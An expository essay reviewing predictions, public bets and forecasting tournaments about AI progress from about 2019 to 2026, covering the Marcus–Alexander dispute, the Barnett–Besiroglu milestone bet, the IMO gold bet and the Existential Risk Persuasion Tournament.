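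The testers didn't agree on what counted as a pass either. One prompt describes a defence lawyer whose suit trousers are stained and who owns a clean, stylish bathing suit. The newer GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court, with a warning that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander gave that answer half a mark, and Davis and Marcus gave a very similar one none. Surge AI sells human evaluations to AI developers, and it gave the prompt to 15 people. Its *Humans vs. Gary Marcus* reports that six of them chose the bathing suit, some plainly as a joke. Marcus had asked GPT-3 to continue a story, which has no single correct continuation.

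The wording of a prompt could matter as much as the model. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, describes putting Marcus's GPT-2 questions to GPT-3 inside an imaginary conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". GPT-3 handled all the questions tried by the time of the post.

Alexander titled his post "AI Size Solves Flubs", but his test could not isolate the effect of size. He called the newer GPT-3 bigger, though OpenAI had not published its size. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, whose training to follow instructions may account for much of the improvement.

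### What would have proved either man wrong

The narrower of Alexander's two claims was that each GPT failure on Marcus's lists "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model". Pinker restated this as a rule that every scaled-up GPT will avoid the blunders critics found in the one before. A tester could refute it by retrying a fixed list on the next model and finding that many failures remained. Alexander himself counted only 4.5 out of 6 failures as corrected, so the claim was already false if "each" is taken literally. GPT-4's score of 15 out of 15 fits the claim much better, although the prompts had been online for months and may have been in its training data. A commenter reworded a couple of them and reported that GPT-4 did just as well.

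Marcus barely disputed the narrow claim. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* he denied that the models had acquired "cognitive models of the world", and counting correct answers to his old questions could not settle whether they had.

Alexander's broad claim was that models like GPT might keep improving until they reason as well as people. In his second essay for Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that some future GPT, "not necessarily 4, but 5, or 10, or whatever", might solve every reasoning problem. No particular model's failure could refute this, because a larger one might still succeed. He said he was close to 50-50 on it, and he objected that Marcus seemed to have ruled it out.

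Marcus instead offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failed reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4, and if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus set no number for "lots", so Alexander might have lost even if the model failed only one prompt in a thousand. Nobody could have checked whether GPT-4 met the design condition either, because OpenAI withheld the details, as Marcus complained.

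Pressed for something firmer, Marcus wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if GPT-10 were just like GPT-3 but bigger, and could watch whole films, read whole novels and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This is a real and demanding test. But he required that the model have "no extra bells and whistles", and developers now add a great deal of training after pretraining, so a model that passed after such training would not refute his claim.

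Alexander came closest to a scorable position by listing five forecasts with probabilities.

| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's response |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Agreed |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | "Deep learning-based" is too vague to exclude anything |
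| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too loose |
| It will also not depend on deliberately added symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours | 66% | Under 20%, since he put the need for symbols at 80% |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | About 10%, since he put the need for a shift at 90% |

The forecast about symbolic systems clearly separates Alexander and Marcus. If AGI arrives without them, Alexander's Brier score is 0.12 and Marcus's is 0.64. If AGI needs them, the scores are 0.44 and 0.04. But to score the forecast, the two would have to agree that AGI had arrived and on what counts as a symbolic system. Marcus said it should count as a paradigm shift if a language model were only one component of a larger system that had a separate memory for storing and retrieving statements. A scaling believer could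 call the same system a language model with added memory.

### Three practices that people call goalpost shifting

Goalpost shifting means changing the standard for success after seeing a result, in order to protect a claim. Alexander in effect accused Marcus of this when he described Marcus's successive lists. Marcus answered that his goalposts had not moved since *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with Davis before either had heard of GPT-2. People use the phrase for three practices, but only one clearly fits this definition.

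Replacing a failed test with a harder one to protect a claim is moving the goalposts. Marcus came close to this when he wrote that it might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one" to break GPT-4. He had used failures on short prompts as evidence that language models lack understanding, and he was ready to switch to longer prompts and keep that conclusion if the short ones stopped working. But he said so before GPT-4 existed, and his demand for reliable reasoning had not changed.

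It is legitimate to refine a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque thought a program would need common sense to get such questions right. No system did much better than chance in a 2016 contest, but by November 2019 one had scored 90.1%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that solving the puzzles did not show common sense.

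Douglas Hofstadter raised this objection years before any program succeeded. In February 2011 he emailed Davis to warn that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow task "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". So the objection was not invented to explain the result away, though it could look like another excuse because Marcus was one of the co-authors. The episode also shows why critics can treat passes and failures differently. If anyone with common sense would pass a test, failing it is evidence of lacking common sense, but a program without common sense might still pass. A critic who relies on this reasoning should also name a test that would count in the model's favour.

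Some people accused of moving their goalposts never made a testable prediction. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes Marcus as saying that AI is "closer to Microsoft Excel than it is to humans". He proposes no way to measure that distance, so no later model could prove him wrong. A commenter on the GPT-4 rerun defended critics who keep finding new faults, because nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence. That is a good defence of someone who says that a particular model is not yet AGI, but not of someone who forecasts what larger models will be unable to do, because a forecaster can choose which task to test.

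### What believers meant by scaling

Believers' predictions were often no more precise than skeptics'. Aschenbrenner credited a few hundred people with being willing to "trust the trendlines", but that phrase alone doesn't specify which line to follow, how far to extend it or how large a miss would show that the trend had broken. Kaplan's team could answer those questions for loss, and Finnveden had rough answers for test scores. Without such answers, a believer can choose a line afterwards, when some have kept rising and others have flattened.

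Branwen's maxim that testing can't prove a model lacks an ability also gave believers a way to dismiss bad results. The Hawking conversation shows that the maxim has some merit. But no test can refute a believer who discounts every failure this way, just as no test can refute a critic who discounts every pass.

The word "scaling" also changed meaning. In 2020 it mainly meant larger pretraining runs. Alexander still used it roughly that way in 2022, when he described the scaling hypothesis as the view that "GPT-like AIs get better with scale". From late 2024, developers got large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before answering. These methods also use more compute, and people began to call them scaling too.

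The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, from early 2025, listed questions that the free version of ChatGPT had recently answered badly for Marcus. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made none of the mistakes he had spotted. The post treats this as evidence that scaling had not run out, because o1 is still a language model, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". It criticises Marcus's Twitter profile, which said he had warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out, but it accepts that scaling "will run out at some point". The two sides therefore disagreed only about when scaling would run out, and Marcus's profile gave no date.

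Dwarkesh Patel raised this difficulty with Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Patel said that public trends three years earlier had shown how loss fell over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. He asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei replied that he still held the same hypothesis as in 2017. According to a summary on Stellar Moments, he also thinks gains from reinforcement learning follow the same pattern as gains from pretraining.

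Amodei is probably consistent if he counts o1's success as evidence for scaling, because by his account the 2017 memo already covered more than text prediction. But the memo was not public, so it isn't evidence of what other believers meant. The scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 concerned pretraining loss, so o1's success neither confirms nor refutes it.

Skeptics drew the opposite lesson from the same change. According to the description of the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation between Marcus and the physicist Brian Greene, the "just scale it" hypothesis is "quietly being abandoned". On this reading, developers turned to reinforcement learning because larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and their success shows that people who asked for new ideas were right. In 2022 Marcus had emphasised the BIG-Bench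 paper's statement that progress on some tasks "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". But "new approaches" is so broad that it would cover almost anything that later worked.

A fair reader has to judge each forecast by what the forecaster meant by "scaling" at the time. If a forecaster in 2020 wrote only about larger pretraining runs, then o1's gains count neither for nor against that forecast. Kokotajlo deserves at least partial credit for them because he wrote in 2021 about running models for longer. Chollet's ARC test is unusual in producing a separate result for each meaning of "scaling".

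### Which statements to compare

A statement from 2019 to 2023 should enter the comparison if it meets four conditions.

1. Its author published it with a date, before seeing the result or using the model in question.
2. It is about future models. *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, a position paper with 21 problems by Arkoudas (2023), fails here because it describes a model that already existed.
3. It names an ability, a test or a quantity, so that a believer and a skeptic could have agreed beforehand on what would make it false.
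4. Informed people on the other side would have disputed it. Alexander's 97% forecast fails because Marcus agreed with it.

An undated prediction that larger models will eventually do something can be proved right but never wrong, and the reverse is true of a prediction that they never will. Scoring such predictions without a deadline can therefore only add to the believers' successes and the skeptics' errors. The simplest remedy is to judge all of them by what models could do by the end of 2023.

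| Statement | Include? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's benchmark curves, 2020 | Yes | They give expected scores for a stated amount of compute |
| Bender and Koller on "Three plus five equals", 2020 | Yes | They said any pure language model would fail |
| LeCun on the object on the table, 2022 | Yes | He named a fact that he said text could not teach |
| Alexander's narrow claim, as Pinker restated it, 2022 | Yes | Anyone can retry the listed failures on the next model |
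| Marcus's seven predictions for GPT-4, 2022 | Some | Few people disputed that the known faults would persist |
| Marcus's lists of GPT-2 and GPT-3 failures | No | They record what existing models did |
| "Trust the trendlines" | No | It names no line or threshold, and dates from 2024 |
| AI is closer to Excel than to humans | No | It comes with no test |

These rules put people who made specific predictions at a disadvantage. Bender, Koller and LeCun each named something that a larger model would not do, and each gets a mark against them, while a skeptic who said only that something was missing is not scored. Believers who wrote only that progress would continue are not scored either. A comparison should therefore report how many statements it left out on each side, as well as how the rest turned out.

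## Wagers between the two sides

A bet meets most of those conditions automatically, because the two sides have to write down beforehand what would settle the question and by what date. Being wrong also has a consequence, even if it is only losing $100 and admitting the error publicly. People arguing about AI progress made several bets between 2021 and 2024, and some have now reached their deadlines.

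The stakes show roughly how confident each side was. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars breaks even if the chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), one man pays $5,000 if no crash comes by the end of 2026 and collects $25,000 if one does. The bet is worth taking for him only if he thinks the chance of a crash is above 16.7% (5,000/30,000), but his actual estimate could be much higher.

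### The offer of April 2022

In early April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that this was "strongly overstated" and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Both were forecasters who published on LessWrong themselves, and both soon worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu helped to found. They were closer to the believers' circle than to the academic skeptics.

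They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one of them would be met by the deadline. The right-hand column shows the status on 1 January 2026, the earlier of their two deadlines.

| Milestone | By January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU | No qualifying result known |
| A single training run of over 10³⁰ FLOP, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | No published estimate clearly qualifies |
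| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Met: OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on 500 of the problems in September 2024 |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | No qualifying result known |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Met: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Not met |
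| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met |

They offered two versions, and each had one taker. Tomás B., a LessWrong member, took the even-money bet to 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger, who worked on AI safety, took the bet to 2030, which they had offered at "3:1 odds (in our favor)", meaning they would win three times as much as they could lose.

| Deadline | Their stake | Taker's stake | They break even if the chance of at most one milestone is | The taker breaks even if the chance of two or more is |
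|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 January 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% | 75% |

So the 2030 bet did not commit them to predicting slow progress. Barnett wrote in the comments that he expected to lose it and had made it only because the payout was generous enough. Several readers pointed out that the offer did not really contradict the post it answered. The post's author put the chance of danger somewhat above 30%, while anyone taking the longer bet had to be at least 75% sure of two milestones. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should expect them to come first. That argument is fair for the benchmarks but weaker for dishwashing and driving. The post's author replied that a dangerous system might be very good at software and still bad at both tasks.

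Another reader complained that a winner in 2030 would get a 33% return after almost eight years, or about 3.8% a year, which is less than an index fund usually earns. A person who expects a catastrophe also has little use for money paid out after it. Bryan Caplan, the George Mason economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already avoided the second problem in a bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives.

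### Few takers, early concessions

Barnett later said he was surprised that more people had not wanted to bet, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how poor his predictions were. A commenter wondered whether LessWrong members with short timelines believed what they said. The small number of takers is poor evidence that they didn't, because two stakes of $500 used up the $1,000 on offer. At least two other people had written that they would accept, and one of them thought for almost a year that he had a bet. However, a commenter offered to copy the bet for almost any sum at better odds, and nobody is known to have accepted.

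In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that solved about half of the MATH problems. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which are exactly the break-even points. By November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid.

Neither had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required over 80% in each subject. Readers were already announcing defeats, and Barnett gave this as a reason for settling early. One reader argued that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would satisfy the $1 billion condition, and Barnett explained that the money had to be spent on one training run. Although he and Besiroglu had written a full paragraph of criteria for most of the milestones, people still disagreed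 about what counted.

On the written terms, the takers would have won in July 2025, when the Olympiad became the second milestone to be met, less than six months before the 2026 deadline, so the bet was closer than its early end suggests. The FLOP figure was never within reach, since 10³⁰ is 25,000 to 125,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and only the alternative of $1 billion made that milestone plausible. The MMLU condition was also harder than it looked. Researchers at Edinburgh later found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a model that knew the subject well could still score below 80%.

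### Barnett's account of his mistake

In a comment copied on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. (Manifold is a site where users trade on forecasts, mostly with play money.) He had not noticed that if existing trends continued, he should expect to lose. He later estimated that training compute was doubling every six months, and at that rate the largest runs would have passed his threshold in time.

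Barnett's worst error was over MATH. He had relied on its creators' description of it as competition mathematics and on the difficult examples that people quoted. When he finally downloaded the problems, he judged that about 80% of them needed only routine calculation. The previous record, 6.9%, had come from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, because nobody had fine-tuned anything larger. At first he concluded that MATH was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics. One of the people betting against him replied that existing models must then have had the ability all along, which was a reason to expect faster progress. Barnett declined to make a second bet with a replacement for MATH.

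He changed his mind more fully in *Updating my AI timelines*, posted in December 2022. He admitted that he had underrated the returns to scaling and the chance that companies would raise training budgets to $10 billion or more. He had also built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, but had trusted his intuition instead. His median date for AI that makes the world economy grow by over 30% a year moved from about 2070 to 2047, with 2035 as the most likely date.

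This is a better case for trusting trendlines than most of the believers' essays, because Barnett himself named the trends that would have kept him from his mistake. He was a little too harsh on the milestones when he reconsidered the bet, though. He called the MMLU and APPS conditions weak, but three years later nobody had clearly met either.

In January 2023 he took the other side, when Caplan bet him that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of Caplan's midterm exams by January 2029, after ChatGPT had got a D on one. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and soon afterwards on a new one. The bet is still formally open, but Manifold traders put Caplan's chance of winning at 7% in February 2025. The same page lists a bet in which Besiroglu backed deep learning against program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Traders put his chance of beating Mike Knoop,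 the co-founder of ARC Prize, at 87%.

### The image bet

Scott Alexander's bet was about image generation. In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought they showed that the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving them fully might require human-level AI. Vitor also reminded him that in 2020 Alexander had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about mid-2022.

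*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms of Alexander's bet with Vitor. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image model five prompts, including one for an oil painting of a man looking at a cat in a top hat inside a factory, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Otherwise Vitor would win $100. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

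| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | The same images | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT's image generator | Branwen | 5 |

Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had won a three-year bet in three months. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had the company's professional raters judge the images. They accepted the image of the cat but rejected the llama because its tail had no clear bell, and the farmer because his basketball was more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

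Metaculus, a forecasting site, then asked its users whether an image model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, and the question resolved No. According to Alexander, users of another market gave 62%. The 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.38 for the 62% forecast. It was a near miss, decided by one prompt, but the forecasters had been far too sure that a strict judge would agree.

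No one disputes that Alexander eventually won the bet. But his original remark was wrong, because the problems took two and a half years to go away, even by his own more generous grading. Vitor would have won a bet with a one-year deadline.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but objected that Alexander treated five prompts as proof that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer can easily train a model on many variations of a known problem. Marcus had thought it a "stupid bet" in 2022 for that reason. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

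Marcus was right to object to the word "mastered", and Alexander himself had published the model's failure on a harder prompt about a fox. But Marcus also reported that the model drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt was new but much like those in the bet, so memorising the old ones would hardly explain the success. The model seems to have learned to combine ordinary objects as asked, while still failing when the objects had the wrong number of limbs. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and invited Alexander to bet on it, but he didn't define "easy".

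### The Mathematical Olympiad

The argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in late 2021 produced one bet, on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability at 8% and took Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as 16%. They staked only reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

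In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold, taking up to three days on some problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies reached the gold standard in July 2025. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. The deadline was still ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the end of 2025 and Christiano of a system built before that year's contest. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked traders to use his own, more precise version. The market resolved Yes and he confirmed the result.

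Yudkowsky won, though neither forecast well. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better. Christiano did better on a side forecast, where he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He defined the hardest problem by a rule that usually picked problem 6. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, the models that won gold in 2025 all failed problem 6.

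The people who knew the contest or the field best mostly expected more of AI. Daniel Paleka, a former silver medallist who had helped run a harder competition, told Christiano that machines could probably already solve most of the geometry, and that a gold required far less than solving the hardest problem. Another commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would go higher than 16%. Christiano warned that people could learn little from the bet about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

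### Marcus's offers

Gary Marcus has proposed more bets than any other prominent skeptic. After Elon Musk wrote in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 on five predictions. In 2029, he wrote, AI would still be unable to

1. watch a film and explain what is happening,
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it,
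3. cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen,
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or
5. turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do three of the tasks. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000 within a week, but Musk never answered. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that people who hype AI's near-term prospects should have to stand by their claims.

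The terms may have favored Musk more than Marcus intended. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* listed a related forecast of 96% that at least three of the five achievements would come before 2030. By then Marcus had clarified that one system must do all three, which makes the bet harder to win against him. Nobody had accepted the offer when he made the change.

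Musk also ignored bets that Marcus would probably have won. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). The date passed without such a system. In August 2026, Musk predicted superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) writes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he again offered $1 million and heard nothing.

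Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI after six years. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. They left out physical tasks such as cooking. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help, so AI must manage at least one of these for Brundage to win.

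By the formula, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even, while Marcus needs 9%. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus put Brundage's chance at 17%, at which he would lose about $16,000 on average. But the odds may be weaker evidence of his confidence than they seem, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Marcus and Brundage also ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

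### Who bet, and who did not

| Bet | Expected faster progress | Expected slower progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones by 2026 | Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu | Tomás B. won $500 |
| Milestones by 2030 | Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | Helm-Burger won $500 |
| Image prompts by June 2025 | Alexander | Vitor | Alexander won $100 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Yudkowsky won one bit of credit |
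| Caplan's exams by 2029 | Barnett | Caplan | Open, Barnett strongly favoured |
| Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage | Marcus | Open, Marcus favoured in January 2025 |
| Three of five tasks in 2029 | Musk | Marcus | Musk never accepted |

The person who expected faster progress won all four settled bets. A bet that something will happen by a certain date can end early only in favor of the person who expects it, but this bias has little effect here because the deadlines of three of the four have passed. The unanswered offers to Musk distort the tally more. If he had accepted the one about the end of 2025, the table would include a large win for a skeptic.

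Most of the people who lost these bets were insiders, not the skeptics Aschenbrenner had in mind. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Barnett and Besiroglu belonged to the same network as the people who beat them. Vitor was the only outsider to lose, and Marcus had never heard of him. Yann LeCun, Emily Bender, Steven Pinker and Douglas Hofstadter are not known to have bet on any of their claims about language models. LessWrong members admire people who bet on their beliefs, and several praised Barnett for it when he conceded, but a professor gains little by betting $500 with a stranger on a forum.

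The winners don't represent the believers any better. Yudkowsky doubted that scaling would get as far as it did, and neither Tomás B. nor Helm-Burger had written one of the well-known forecasts. The only senior figure from OpenAI or Anthropic in the table is Brundage, who bet after he had left OpenAI. Staff who had seen private results could hardly have bet fairly on the next model, which is one reason the wagers were mostly between people who read the same public papers.

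## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Each of those bets records the views of two people who had chosen to argue. In tournaments and surveys, dozens or hundreds of people answered the same question before the outcome was known, and many had never taken a side on scaling. Their forecasts are the best evidence of what informed outsiders expected, although people chose whether to answer and few AI specialists took part in the tournaments.

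### Scores on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether a result fell within the range they thought likely.

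| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Within the forecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

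The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters began. They expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43, to about 50%. Google published the record-breaking model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. But they also expected only 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025, so the timing of one paper explains little of the error. The deadline doesn't explain the MMLU miss, because DeepMind had published Chinchilla's score three months earlier.

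Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. When he first saw their forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025, he wrote that it "still just seems wild to me". He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even more pessimistic, but he based this on conversations rather than registered predictions. The conversations included a remark that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do.

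Neither the small prizes, about $20 per participant for each question, nor Hypermind's limit on how wide a distribution people could enter explains the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, forecast the 2022 score and missed by more than the Hypermind crowd. He admitted that his prediction was poor, and thought the result would almost certainly have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Barnett and Besiroglu, whose wager used the same two benchmarks, had also underestimated progress on MATH.

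A reader suggested forecasting from the history of earlier benchmarks, which required no belief in scaling. Scores often jump soon after researchers publish a new benchmark, because few people have yet tried hard to do well on it. On LAMBADA, a word-guessing test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone who checked a few such histories in 2021 would have thought a big jump on MATH much more likely, though the reader acknowledged that this was easy to say afterwards.

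Forecasts for the second year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt registered in July 2022 for June 2023 with those of other groups. The best MATH score, 69.6% from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% fell at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but again missed badly on MMLU. Their July 2022 median for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

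Steinhardt also wrote that he expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models. He was right, though he slightly underrated how much they would help. He had been too pessimistic the year before, and a year of public results was enough for him to correct this. By the middle of 2022, then, an attentive outsider could forecast these scores without any special connection to the laboratories.

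A participant in Hypermind's contest and another tournament that year wrote in the comments that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Other participants may have had similar knowledge and used it, which would make the crowds look better at forecasting than they were.

### Superforecasters and specialists

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, such as a place in the top 2% for accuracy in a contest sponsored by the US intelligence community. The rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. Over four stages,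 participants made forecasts, explained them, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) summed up the outcome in its headline as "They were all wrong". The article drew on the institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each of the two groups assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

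| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The headline fits the superforecasters better than the specialists, whose 43.5% on QuALITY was not a serious error. Both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' Olympiad figure gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gets 0.95. Measured in bits, as in Paul Christiano's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the specialists outscored the superforecasters by 1.9, nearly twice what Yudkowsky won. The specialists' figure was about the same as the 8% with which Christiano lost, although the terms may have differed. The superforecasters gave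 their much lower figure later than Christiano gave his, when Minerva's result was already public.

Some of the specialists' advantage came from following the news. Although Minerva had just reached 50.3% on MATH, the superforecasters' first-stage forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thought they had failed to predict Minerva and the specialists may have heard of it in time. Later in the tournament, one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results "as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

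Across all 38 questions, the specialists had no advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The climate technology questions show why the specialists' lead on AI disappeared in the overall results.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Actual |
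|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide that machines removed from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

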